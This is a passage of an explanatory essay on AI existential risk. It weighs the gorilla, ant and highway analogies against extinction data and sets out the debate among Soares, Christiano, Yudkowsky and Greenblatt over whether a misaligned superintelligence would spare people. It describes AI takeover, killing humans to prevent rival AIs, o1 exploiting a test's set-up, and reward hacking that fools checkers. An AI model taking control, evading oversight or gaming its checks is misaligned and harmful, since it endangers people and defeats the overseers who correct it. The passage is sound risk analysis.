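Thompson's case for trade assumes that people can punish an AI or offer it something. Wild animals can rarely do either when humans want their land, and humans have wiped out hundreds of species, often without meaning to. Several prominent scientists have used these extinctions to explain how a superhuman system might destroy people. They are also the closest thing the original argument has to historical evidence, since nobody has observed a system much more capable than humanity.

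### Gorillas, ants, a highway and a rhinoceros

The best-known version is the gorilla problem, from Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans choose to allow them. Russell defines the problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. This is broader than survival, since gorillas still exist. He also doesn't rest his case on the comparison. He writes that if people had only a vague fear of more intelligent beings, their one plausible response would be to ban research on general-purpose AI of human ability, which he thinks is unlikely. He therefore asks what exactly would go wrong, and gives Wiener's answer that people would put the wrong purpose into the machine.

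The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humans to ants when a teacher asked him on Reddit in October 2015 what to tell students about AI. He replied that the real risk was competence rather than malice. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he wrote, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants" (Future of Life Institute, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). UPI (2015) reported that Hawking took weeks to compose his replies, so the example was carefully considered. Rendall and colleagues still quoted it in October 2026 to illustrate harm done as a by-product.

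In an interview for the documentary *iHuman*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that people are fond of animals but don't ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He expected fully autonomous AI to treat people the same way by default. The film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei interviewed him for the documentary between 2016 and 2019, according to a description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

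In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark wrote that people exterminated the West African black rhino without hating rhinos. He wrote that people were smarter than the rhinos and "had different goals for how to use their habitats and horns".

These versions have a partly shared origin, because Russell, Hawking and Tegmark wrote a 2014 article on superintelligent AI with the physicist Frank Wilczek. According to *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Yoshua Bengio has since said that humanity drove hundreds of other species extinct, largely by accident. His claim is easier to check than the earlier versions.

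### How many species, and from what causes

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the standard list of species at risk. The World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019) reported 873 recorded extinctions since 1500 and 28,338 threatened species, 27% of those that the IUCN had assessed. The Serbian news report *Alarmantni podaci na Crvenoj listi* (2026) reported that the number of threatened species had reached 50,633 by December 2026. Most of the increase came from assessing more species, since the threatened share had risen only to 28%. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated in 2019 that about a million species face extinction. This figure is much higher, and rougher, because it includes species that nobody has assessed individually.

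Annual extinction figures are less informative than they seem because they record when species were declared extinct, which can be long after they died out. Noticias Ambientales' *Last year 44 species were declared extinct* counts 310 species that the IUCN moved to the extinct category in five years, but many of them had died out much earlier. Down To Earth's *SOE 2026 extinction tracker* mentions three Australian bandicoots that the IUCN listed as extinct the first time it assessed them.

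Estimates of the share of species lost vary widely. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports that Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona analysed 912 documented extinctions over the past 500 years, in data covering nearly two million species. That is about 0.05% of those species. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites a rate of 150 to 260 extinctions per million species per year over the same period, compared with a natural rate of 0.1 to 1. Over 500 years, the higher rate would eliminate 7.5% to 13% of all species, leaving at least 87% alive. Much of the gap between the estimates is due to unrecorded extinctions. *Circling the drain*, a paper on the extinction crisis, says that many small, little-studied invertebrates have undoubtedly disappeared without anyone recording it.

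The causes have changed too. Invasive species on islands caused most of the extinctions that Saban and Wiens studied, according to the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*. The main threat now is habitat destruction. IPBES ranks changes in the use of land and sea first among five causes of damage to nature today, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting and fishing, climate change, pollution, and, last, invasive species.

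Extinctions also appear to have slowed. Saban and Wiens found that losses rose steeply in the 1800s and early 1900s and then fell in most groups. A related paper, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025), counted 102 extinct genera, which are groups of closely related species. According to Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, about three quarters of these genera lived only on islands, and many died out soon after people arrived. The slowdown might be partly due to conservation. It might also mean that the most vulnerable island species are already gone.

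These findings support Bengio's phrase "largely by accident". Sailors did not carry rats to islands in order to kill the birds. People released some predators on purpose, such as mongooses to control rats, but the native animals the mongooses ate were not the target. Habitat loss is similar. A farmer who clears a forest wants the land, and perhaps the timber, and does not need the orangutans to die to get either.

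### Which extinctions were by-products

Sorting individual cases into hostile, instrumental and incidental harm shows that the comparison covers more than one danger.

| Animal | What people wanted | How it died out | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bramble Cay melomys | Energy from coal, oil and gas | Rising seas flooded its island | Incidental |
| Birds of Lord Howe Island | To sail a cargo ship | Rats came ashore and ate eggs and birds | Incidental |
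| Passenger pigeon | Meat | Commercial hunting, along with loss of forest | Mainly instrumental |
| Steller's sea cow | Meat, fat and hides | Hunting | Instrumental |
| Thylacine | To protect sheep | Bounty hunting, probably with other causes | Instrumental |
| West African black rhino | Horn | Poaching | Instrumental |

The Bramble Cay melomys was a small rodent that lived on one low island between Australia and New Guinea. Seawater repeatedly washed over the island and killed the plants the animal depended on, and scientists who searched for it in 2014 found none. Most of the people whose emissions helped to raise the sea had never heard of the melomys. Its extinction did not help them produce electricity, which makes this a clear case of incidental harm.

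In 1918 a steamship ran aground on Lord Howe Island, east of Australia, and rats got ashore. Within about ten years, five kinds of bird found nowhere else had disappeared. People caused these extinctions indirectly, by starting a process they had not planned and could not stop. Most of the extinctions in Saban and Wiens's data resemble this one.

Hunting is harder to classify than the table suggests. Hunters killed passenger pigeons for meat, but the species' extinction was of no use to any of them. The trade in the birds collapsed well before the last one died in a zoo in 1914. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee, died out about 27 years after Europeans first described it in 1741. A single patient owner, like the "rational autocrat" in Thompson's model, would have left enough animals to breed. Competing hunters had little reason to hold back, because others could take any animal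 they spared. Rival AIs could drive people extinct in the same way, even if each AI would gain from keeping people alive.

The thylacine was a striped, dog-like marsupial that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The government of Tasmania paid a bounty for dead ones between 1888 and 1909, and the last known animal died in a zoo in 1936. People killed thylacines because the animals interfered with something people wanted, so thylacines would have been safer if they had been harmless. Their case corresponds to the machine that removes the engineer at the off switch because the engineer could interfere with its goal.

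Tegmark's rhino example does not fit his conclusion that people would most likely die as "a banal side effect" of what a superintelligence was doing. Poachers killed the rhinos deliberately, for their horns, so the example is closer to Yudkowsky's line about atoms than to Hawking's dam. The West African black rhino, which the IUCN declared extinct in 2011, was also only a subspecies, and other black rhinos survive in eastern and southern Africa. Hawking's ants and Sutskever's highway are better examples of indifference, although neither involves extinction, since flooding an anthill usually leaves plenty of ants of the same species elsewhere.

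### The comparison as an argument

Put as an argument, the comparison runs:

- Humans are far more capable than other animals.
- Humans have destroyed other species without wishing to.
- A superhuman AI would stand to people roughly as people stand to other animals.
- So a superhuman AI might destroy people without wishing to.

The melomys is one clear case, and one is enough to show that one kind of being can drive another extinct without hating it. This answers anyone who thinks that a machine would need to hate people to be dangerous to them. Sutskever's version adds that the harm doesn't require strict indifference either, since humans love animals but build the highway anyway. Tegmark similarly asks whether an orangutan whose forest people are clearing would be reassured to hear that more intelligent beings are automatically kinder.

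The argument is much weaker with "will" in place of "might". The human record gives no usable probability in either direction, and if it were a forecast, it would favour survival, since most species have survived. *Are we witnessing Earth's sixth mass extinction?* reports that Saban called past extinctions "weak and unreliable predictors" of the risk that a given group of animals or plants faces now. Past extinctions can hardly show whether a machine will destroy humans if they can't reliably show which species humans will destroy next.

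It is also unclear which animals people should compare themselves with. There are eight billion humans, spread across the world and able to eat almost anything, so they have little in common with a flightless bird on a single island. But they are large animals that use a great deal of land and can fight back. The closest comparison might be with Neanderthals and the other human species that disappeared as modern humans spread, though researchers still disagree about how much modern humans contributed to their extinction.

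Extinction is a poor measure of harm because many species survive as a small remnant. Tegmark adds that people have killed off 83% of wild mammals (measured by total mass), while Science News reports that less than 2% of mammal genera have died out in the last 500 years. If the human population fell by 83%, about 6.6 billion people would be gone, but humanity would not count as extinct. Birds may be heading the same way. NDTV's *New IUCN Red List reveals 48,646 species now at risk of extinction* reports that 11.5% of bird species are under threat, but 61% have declining populations.

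#### Humans pay to keep other species alive

Conservation is the most obvious counterexample. The number of mountain gorillas rose from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand by 2018, after decades of work by rangers, vets and governments. In 2019, a century after the shipwreck, the authorities on Lord Howe Island began a campaign to poison every rat. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, or for many other goals with little material benefit. He takes this as a reason to think that an AI with even a slight concern for people might spare them.

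Conservation shows that a powerful species can care about weaker ones. But people protect gorillas because they value them, and a system of the kind P2 describes does not value people at all. Conservation is therefore evidence about how likely such a system is, not about what it would do. Soares doubts that slight concern would save anyone. He thinks that even people who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own tastes.

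Russell's version of the comparison holds even when humans conserve a species. Mountain gorillas recovered because humans decided to protect them, and humans could reverse that decision. The gorillas' survival depends on a choice they have no part in, which is the position Russell wants people to avoid.

#### Animals did not design humans

Gorillas did not choose what humans would want, but people choose how to train an AI, can examine it before they release it, and could decline to build it. Russell similarly argues that AI differs from an invasion by a superior alien civilisation because people have some say over it. This is a large disanalogy, and the whole field of alignment depends on it. How reassuring it is depends on whether designers can give a system the goals they intend.

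People also face a risk that animals don't, because people design the AI. They could build a second superintelligence to rival the first, which Soares expects the first to guard against, whereas gorillas can't create a rival to humans. A superintelligence might therefore kill people deliberately as a threat, as farmers killed thylacines to protect their sheep, rather than incidentally, as ants die when a valley is flooded.

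#### Humans could not remake the planet, and need it themselves

Humans have never had the power to rebuild the Earth's surface for a single purpose. They also breathe the same air as other animals and depend on many of the same soils, rivers and insects, so keeping the planet habitable for themselves keeps it habitable for many other species. People would not have that protection if a machine were more powerful than they are.

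Russell imagines a machine that people ask to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a fast catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. Tegmark imagines an AI that removes the oxygen to stop metal from corroding, though he thinks something less predictable is much more likely. No human company would knowingly do either, however little it cared about wildlife, because its own staff would die. Sutskever thought it pretty likely that solar panels and data centres would one day cover the entire surface of the Earth. Humans have left most species alive partly because they could not do such things and did not want to live on a planet where someone had. To that extent, the survival of most species is weak evidence of how people would fare with a superhuman AI.

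### What happens when an animal stops being useful

Judged by total mass alone, the animals that have fared best are those useful to humans. *Circling the drain* estimates that domesticated animals made up 76% of the total mass of vertebrates in 2015, humans 23% and wildlife 1%, although the estimate leaves out birds, amphibians and seals. Of the estimated total of 1,850 million tons, about 1,400 million tons were domesticated animals and less than 20 million tons were wild ones.

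Being useful to humans protects a population but not the individuals in it. Farmers decide which cattle breed and usually slaughter beef cattle within two or three years, though cattle can live for about twenty. Being useful also didn't protect the original form of the species. Cattle descend from the aurochs, a large wild ox. People bred some aurochs into animals that were easier to handle and gave more milk, while hunting and farming destroyed the rest. The last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627.

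Soares expects a capable AI to go further. He thinks one big reason people haven't taken cows apart for materials is that they don't yet know how to reassemble the pieces into something more useful than a cow. If companies learn to grow good meat in factories, the number of cows may collapse. By the same reasoning, an AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. The system described in P1 might not have the technological limit that protects cows for now.

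The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, after cars, trucks and tractors had taken over their work. This required no hostility and very little planning. Owners sold some animals for slaughter and did not breed replacements for the others. The number has since recovered to roughly seven million, about a quarter of the 1915 figure. People keep most of these horses for pleasure, which favours the kinds they enjoy.

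A useless animal can be protected by people's affection, but also by being hard to get rid of. Rats and cockroaches are worse than useless to most people, and they thrive for the second reason. That protection lasts until someone has both a reason to remove the animals and a method that works, as the poisoning campaign on Lord Howe Island shows.

Unlike horses, people who lost their economic value could own property, vote for pensions and hire lawyers. They could live on income from their property, or on taxes that their governments collected from the machines, as long as somebody enforced the laws. These protections could sustain humanity in an economy that didn't need human labour, but they would be much less effective against a system that could ignore the courts, the police and the army.

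## Whether an indifferent system would leave people alive

According to P4, an indifferent system would destroy what people need to live by taking resources on a large scale, and nothing would restrain it. Either claim could be false. The system might get what it needs without making the Earth uninhabitable, or it might have a reason to keep people alive, such as a slight concern for them, a bargain or a need for their help.

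### How people might die

| What the system does | How people die | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a vast industry on Earth | Heat and pollution make the planet unliveable | Incidental |
| Strips the Earth for fuel and materials | It uses their bodies, or they starve once the soil and crops are gone | Instrumental for the bodies, incidental for the starvation |
| Surrounds the Sun with solar collectors | The Earth freezes | Incidental |
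| Stops people from building a rival AI | It kills anyone who might do so | Instrumental |
| Fights people or other AIs for control | Weapons, engineered diseases and threats that it carries out | Mainly instrumental |

Incidental deaths would require an enormous amount of industry, so they would probably come late. The system could kill people for advantage much earlier, while they were still strong enough to threaten it.

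Nate Soares and Paul Christiano disagree about how hard it would be for an AI to protect itself from people, who might build a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that taking people apart sounds much easier than monitoring them closely enough to ensure they never build a second superintelligence, especially as they would try to evade the monitoring. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation of AIs could make itself safe from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion added that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with the amount that keeps the person alive.

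Both could be right at different times. An AI that had just seized power might have no quick way to protect itself other than killing people, whereas one that had run the planet for years could watch everybody with little effort. It could also stop people from building a rival AI by destroying chip factories and data centres, which would leave people poorer but alive.

### How much industry would overheat the Earth

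Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), a study of how long a technological civilisation could keep growing on a planet like the Earth. That is an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much, so waste heat currently has almost no effect on the global climate and matters far less than greenhouse gases.

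Balbi and Lingam calculate the warming by balancing the heat that a planet receives against the heat that it radiates:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + *q*)^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the Earth's average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), and *q* is the waste heat divided by the absorbed sunlight. The fourth root appears because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Nine doublings would multiply energy use by 512, to about 10¹⁶ watts, or nearly a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. The last column of the table uses thresholds from earlier studies that Balbi and Lingam cite.

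| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.01°C | Negligible |
| 9 | 9% | 6°C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | 17% | 12°C | Large regions too hot for people |
| 12 | 68% | 40°C | Close to the point where the Earth starts to lose its water |

Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, doubling every 35 years. At that rate, nine doublings would take about 315 years. An industry of machines that build more machines might grow much faster, and if it doubled every year, the same warming would take nine years. Balbi and Lingam think the formula underestimates the warming because it leaves out atmospheric changes that would add to it.

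Solar power on the ground adds less heat, since most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. But dark panels absorb some light that the planet would otherwise reflect. If the Earth reflected no sunlight at all, the formula would give 27°C of warming.

A system whose only goal was its own output might move its industry into space, where it could collect more sunlight and shed more heat. People would benefit only if it moved early. Growing from humanity's present energy use to the entire output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings, and Earth would become dangerous after about nine if the industry stayed there.

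### What it would cost to leave the Earth its sunlight

Industry in space creates the opposite problem, because collectors around the Sun could leave the Earth dark. The Earth has a radius *R* of about 6,370 km and is a distance *d* of about 150 million km from the Sun. It therefore intercepts this fraction of the Sun's light:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. If a project needed the Sun's entire output for a century, leaving the Earth its share would delay the project by about 1.4 seconds.

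This delay assumes a gap that moves with the Earth. A simpler design might leave a permanent ring-shaped gap covering the Earth's whole orbit. The ring would let through about one part in 23,500 of the Sun's light, which would delay the same project by a day and a half. Even that delay is tiny, but a system that gave people no weight would have no reason to accept either one.

### The argument over slight concern

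In a 2023 essay, Soares responds to people who ask why an AI would bother with the Earth when there is so much more energy elsewhere. He says the AI can take both, as he and Benson-Tilsen had told Tipler. He adds that extra energy early on might let the AI launch space probes sooner. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so earlier probes could reach more of them.

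Christiano replied that Soares should work out how much the AI would gain from killing people. Christiano guessed that it would increase the AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Most of this gain would come from speed, because keeping the Earth liveable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. He thought MIRI's view of how fast AI would progress implied a delay of only hours or days.

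During each year of such a delay, about one part in five billion of the galaxies that humanity could ever reach would move out of range, according to *The precipice* (Ord, 2020).

| What the AI gives up | Cost |
|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion of reachable galaxies |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion of reachable galaxies |
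| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion of reachable galaxies |

The losses from delay fall within or close to Christiano's range. He argued that with so little at stake, even a tiny preference for or against people would affect the outcome more than the resources would. He still thought that an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions, mostly through conflict, but he complained that Soares's essay did not explain why the chance was 50% rather than 1%.

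Soares answered that he had written only about an AI with no concern at all. He thinks making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Even then, he thinks the AI might prefer imitations of humans to real people.

In another exchange, Soares compared this with humans meeting a young alien civilisation. He guessed that humans would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply grant their wishes. Christiano replied that when people try to help a creature and discover that it hates the help, they usually try something else. This seems right about ordinary human kindness, but it applies to an AI only if the AI cares about what people want and not just about having something human-like around. During the discussion, Soares became slightly more inclined to think that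 a misaligned AI would keep existing people and alter them to suit itself, rather than kill them.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) answers enthusiasts for faster AI development who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He points out that Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. That sum is the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's point is that being rich is no reason to pay for something you have no interest in, not that Arnault never gives money away.

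An AI that wanted to keep people alive would need only a tiny share of the Solar System's resources to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that the outcome depends on what the AI wants, not on how much it has. They disagree about how likely it is to want people alive. Yudkowsky's argument shows that abundance alone wouldn't protect people, but it gives no reason to think that an AI would lack even slight concern for them.

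The argument also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects this because companies make more money from AIs that don't give up. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program. The program failed to start, so the model used a flaw in the test's set-up to start it and make it output the answer. He adds that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. A superintelligence that wanted little sunlight would therefore not protect people unless it also restrained the others.

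### Why slight concern might not be enough

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt agrees that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources. But he describes several ways people could die even if the AI had some motive to save them.

The AI might be impatient. A patient AI loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies if it is delayed by a month. An AI that values each year 10% less than the year before would lose almost 1% of everything it hopes to achieve, a share about 500 million times as large. Greenblatt thinks most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would gain less from power that arrived later and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

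Several AIs might also be competing with one another. Suppose two of them double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect the Earth. It would then have half as much industry as its rival and might lose everything in a war. Neither would lose much if both paused, but that requires an agreement that both can trust. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

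Finally, the AI might never get round to sparing people. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of meeting very minor goals that take very few resources and are unrelated to their other work. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Arnault, who would run out of money after fewer than three billion gifts of $77, when far more things than that cost $77. Greenblatt considers such neglect plausible but unlikely in a superintelligence, which might handle small goals much better than a human organisation does.

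Even if slight concern for people leads an AI to keep them alive, it might save less than they hope. The AI might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Or it might scan their brains and run them as software, which Greenblatt thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources, compared with up to a billionth for preserving the Earth. Slight concern would also do little to protect people whose deaths would help the AI win power.

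### Estimates of how many people would die

In what he called low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs had already seized effectively all power, about 50% of living people would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be about 25%. The 50% figure is an average over outcomes that range from almost no deaths to the death of everyone. He also counted people as dead if they were altered without their consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying.

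For deaths from industry, he thought there was an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else, such as aliens they might meet later, would reward them for it. For the reasons above, he thought there was a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. That gives 0.85 × 0.80, or about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He raised this a little because some AIs might care a great deal about people and others might not want to expand quickly.

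| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% | Mainly incidental |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% | Mainly hostile |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% | Instrumental |

Together these come to roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expected about 35% of people to die on average. This adds 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26 percentage points, and brings the expected share of people who die to around 50%.

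Much depends on the 85% estimate, which nobody can measure. One commenter on the notes put it at 10–15% at most, reasoning that if developers had managed to give an AI genuine concern for people, it would probably not have taken over. With 12.5% in place of 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and works falls from about 70% to about 10%.

In a 2026 response, a critic expected about 89% of people to die after a takeover, mainly because it seemed unlikely that a large fraction would die and the rest survive. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight back, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids tend to limit the damage until they fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. The critic compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The critic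 also doubted that a rogue AI would calculate what it would lose by sparing people. When today's models defy people, they have usually lapsed into hallucination or a malicious persona, and a superintelligence in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

The point about resistance is a real problem for Greenblatt's industrial route, in which an AI kills a large fraction of people as a by-product and the survivors cause it no trouble. But it assumes that people could still fight back, whereas Christiano expects an established AI to need almost no resources to guard against them. The comparison with airliners is less persuasive, because a crashing plane doesn't choose how many passengers to save.

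### Whether people would have anything to trade

Thompson argues that an AI with no concern for people might still trade with them. A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that this is because humans can't explain a deal to ants, which could otherwise do a lot of useful work, such as clearing pipes, finding leaks and cleaning the outsides of tall buildings. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so people could hire them for around $5 worth of sugar. For that, they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

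AIs can talk to people, so this obstacle would not exist. Even people with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which might take the AI less effort than killing them. Less encouragingly, Grace also points out that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AIs may eventually do everything humans do.

Comparative advantage is a standard reason in economics to expect trade even between very unequal partners. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

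| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, but it still saves an hour by making all the buns and swapping 30 of them for 15 hot dogs. Yudkowsky points out that this calculation assumes Sylvania goes on existing. Freedonia would do better to seize Sylvania's land if that saved two hours. Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange if keeping people alive were an AI's most productive use of the sunlight they need. Trade could still protect people for a while, because an AI might become powerful before it became better than people at everything.

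### Whether AI would depend on people

Today's AIs rely on people to make their chips, supply their electricity and repair their data centres. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether such dependence would protect people. In their model, copies of an AI spread according to how well they reproduce, as organisms do, and none has to plan or care about anything. Each copy either spends some of its resources on helping people or spends them all on reproducing. Occasionally, a fault in their shared software or hardware hits every copy of an AI at once. People can repair the damaged copies, and may prefer to repair the ones that helped them.

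Helping people is therefore a kind of insurance for the AI. In the simplest case, people repair all the helpful copies and none of the others. Natural selection then favours an AI in which the share of helpful copies is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*k*

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the chance of a fault in each generation of AI, *c* is the fraction of its resources that a copy spends on helping, and *k* is the AI's ability to repair itself divided by people's ability to repair it. Suppose *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%. If the AI can't repair itself at all, 20% of the copies help people. If it is a tenth as good at repairs as people are, about 10% do. Once it is about a fifth as good, none do.

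Selection may favour less help than people need, so the human population can shrink even when some copies of the AI are helpful. But Lo and Zhao prove that an AI with no ability to repair itself can't drive the human population to zero, though their proof doesn't rule out enormous loss of life. As the population falls, people repair less, and each fault destroys more of the AI. The AI then does less harm, and the human population can recover. In one of their simulations, the human population declines, the AI collapses, the population recovers, and the AI begins to grow again.

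The protection disappears when AI can repair itself well enough to grow without people. As people decline, their help becomes less valuable, which weakens the AI's incentive to help them and speeds up the decline. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of this situation, each with the same starting conditions but a different series of faults. Within ten human generations, helpful behaviour reached the level people needed in 52% of the simulations. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody knows realistic values for the inputs.

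AI could stop depending on people in several ways. It might put resources into repairing itself, or have so many copies that human help made little difference to each one. People might also stop checking which systems had helped them, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits.

The model leaves out strategy. A system as capable as the one in P1 would probably notice that it needed people and treat this as a problem to solve. Like the paperclip maker with its human miners, it might look after them only until it had machines to replace them. Its dependence on people would then only delay the danger to them.

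### Survival without power

Even if nobody died in an AI takeover, Greenblatt expects that humans would have no power and that the future would probably be much worse. He therefore doubts that people should act very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 90% rather than 10%. Christiano says much the same about the chance of billions of deaths, and adds that he cares a lot about whether humanity builds an excellent civilisation, not just about whether people live.

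Another participant in the discussion of Soares's essay objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that they will almost certainly die could therefore mislead them if the speaker actually expects them to lose control of the future. This is a fair objection and a reason to estimate the risks of death and loss of control separately.

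The line between the two is not always clear. If an AI killed nearly everyone and kept a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, with food and medicine but no say in anything outside, humanity would not be extinct by Greenblatt's definition. But the critic who expected 89% of people to die groups that outcome with extinction.

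## Whether systems trained on human data would be indifferent

Greenblatt thought there was an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, while a commenter on his notes put it at 10–15% at most. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about how training shapes a system's goals, and therefore about whether the kind of system P2 describes is likely or merely possible.

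Early writers mostly imagined that programmers would specify an AI's goal themselves, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Nobody designs a goal system for current language models, which acquire whatever goals they have through training.

### How training shapes a language model

Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They feed it an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token, so the model does best by giving high probability to what people actually write. To predict a worried parent's letter to a doctor, or a blackmailer's letter to a parent, it needs some representation of what parents worry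 about.

After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue a text in the manner of almost any writer. Developers then train it on example conversations so that it writes as one character, a helpful assistant. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes part of this work as developing "the ideal persona" for its model Claude. The company has also written a constitution that sets out how Claude should behave and why.

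Finally, developers use reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. The scores come from people or other models judging an answer, or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

There are reasons to expect training on human data to produce some concern for people. The text is full of people caring about one another and explaining why, and the assistant character that models are trained to play is considerate. But a model can predict a nurse's next sentence without caring whether her patients recover, and it can write a murderer's lines just as well. Reinforcement learning also rewards a trick that fools the checker as highly as honest work.

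Good behaviour in training is also compatible with more than one goal. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the most helpful answer to each is the one the user likes best. A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is to win approval would give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers would differ only on questions where the user could be fooled into preferring a less helpful answer.

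### The case for alien drives

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a trained AI's real goals will almost certainly be strange. Training selects for behaviour, and many different drives could produce the same behaviour. They expect training to produce a tangle of drives that nobody chose but that happen to lead to good conduct in the situations training covers. A much more capable system would have new options, and the best way to satisfy those drives would probably no longer involve people being well or even alive.

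Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sweet food helped because sugar supplied scarce energy. As long as people ate fruit and honey, pursuing sweetness also got them energy. Then people became clever enough to make sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy, and to invent contraception. Both inventions would have been hard to predict from studying those ancestors. Similarly, an AI trained to please its users might end up with a drive for something that merely resembles pleased users, and it might manufacture that thing directly once it could.

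Strange drives would not matter much if a small amount of resources satisfied them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that in a large mixture of preferences "at least one is likely to be open-ended", as Carlsmith quotes them, which is enough to make the AI want more matter and energy. This argument is much stronger if the AI has many drives. If each drive had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, an AI with 100 drives would have a 99% chance of having at least one open-ended drive, but an AI with five would have only a 23% chance. Carlsmith objects that their book gives no strong argument for expecting many drives. An AI might instead care about a single thing, such as some odd version of the reward it received in training.

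The comparison with evolution shows that a long process of selection can produce minds that don't pursue what they were selected for. It is less clear that the comparison supports the prediction that an AI would be indifferent to people. Many people who use contraception also have children and love them, and evolution gave people some compassion for strangers and animals, which did little to spread their genes. If AI training fails in the same way, the AI might still care somewhat about people, though perhaps not enough to save them.

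### How human-like a safe AI has to be

Carlsmith replied to the book in an essay on whether safe AIs need human-like motives. He wrote it shortly before joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, a move he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

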